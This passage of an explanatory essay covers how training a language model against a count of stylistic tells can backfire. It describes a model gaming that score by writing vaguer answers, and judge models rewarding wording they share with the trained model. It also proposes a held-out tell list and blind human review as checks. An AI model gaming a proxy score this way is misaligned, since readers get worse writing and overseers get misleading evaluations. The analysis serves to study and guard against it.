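A count of tells is a reasonable rough measure of style while nobody is training a model to lower it. Once it is a goal, the model can improve its score in ways that don't help readers. Suppose a company scores answers by

score = quality − w × number of tells

where w is the penalty for each tell. A clear explanation has a quality of 8 and four tells, and a vaguer one has a quality of 6 and none. If w is greater than 0.5, the vaguer answer wins.

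Experiments show this kind of damage can happen. In Paech and colleagues' tests, standard preference training against overused phrases made the writing worse, though their own method largely avoided this. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped using em dashes and sounded less natural than Fable 5.1, but this is a weaker example because much else changed between the two. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them trains directly on a count of tells.

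Using a judge model to score style doesn't solve the problem. A company that uses its own model as the judge may reward wording that the judge is likely to produce itself, and so preserve the tells it shares with the model being trained. A higher score from a judge also may not mean that people like the writing more. Arena made a similar objection when critics reported that training on its data had improved a model's score on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions scored by a language model. Arena argued that the improvement didn't represent the votes of real users.

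As a safeguard, a company could penalize half of a long list of tells during training and use the other half only for testing. If the penalized phrases disappeared and the others stayed as common as before, the model would have learned to avoid those phrases without changing its style more generally. The company would still need people to read the old and new answers without knowing which was which, because a model could avoid every tell on the list and still write badly.
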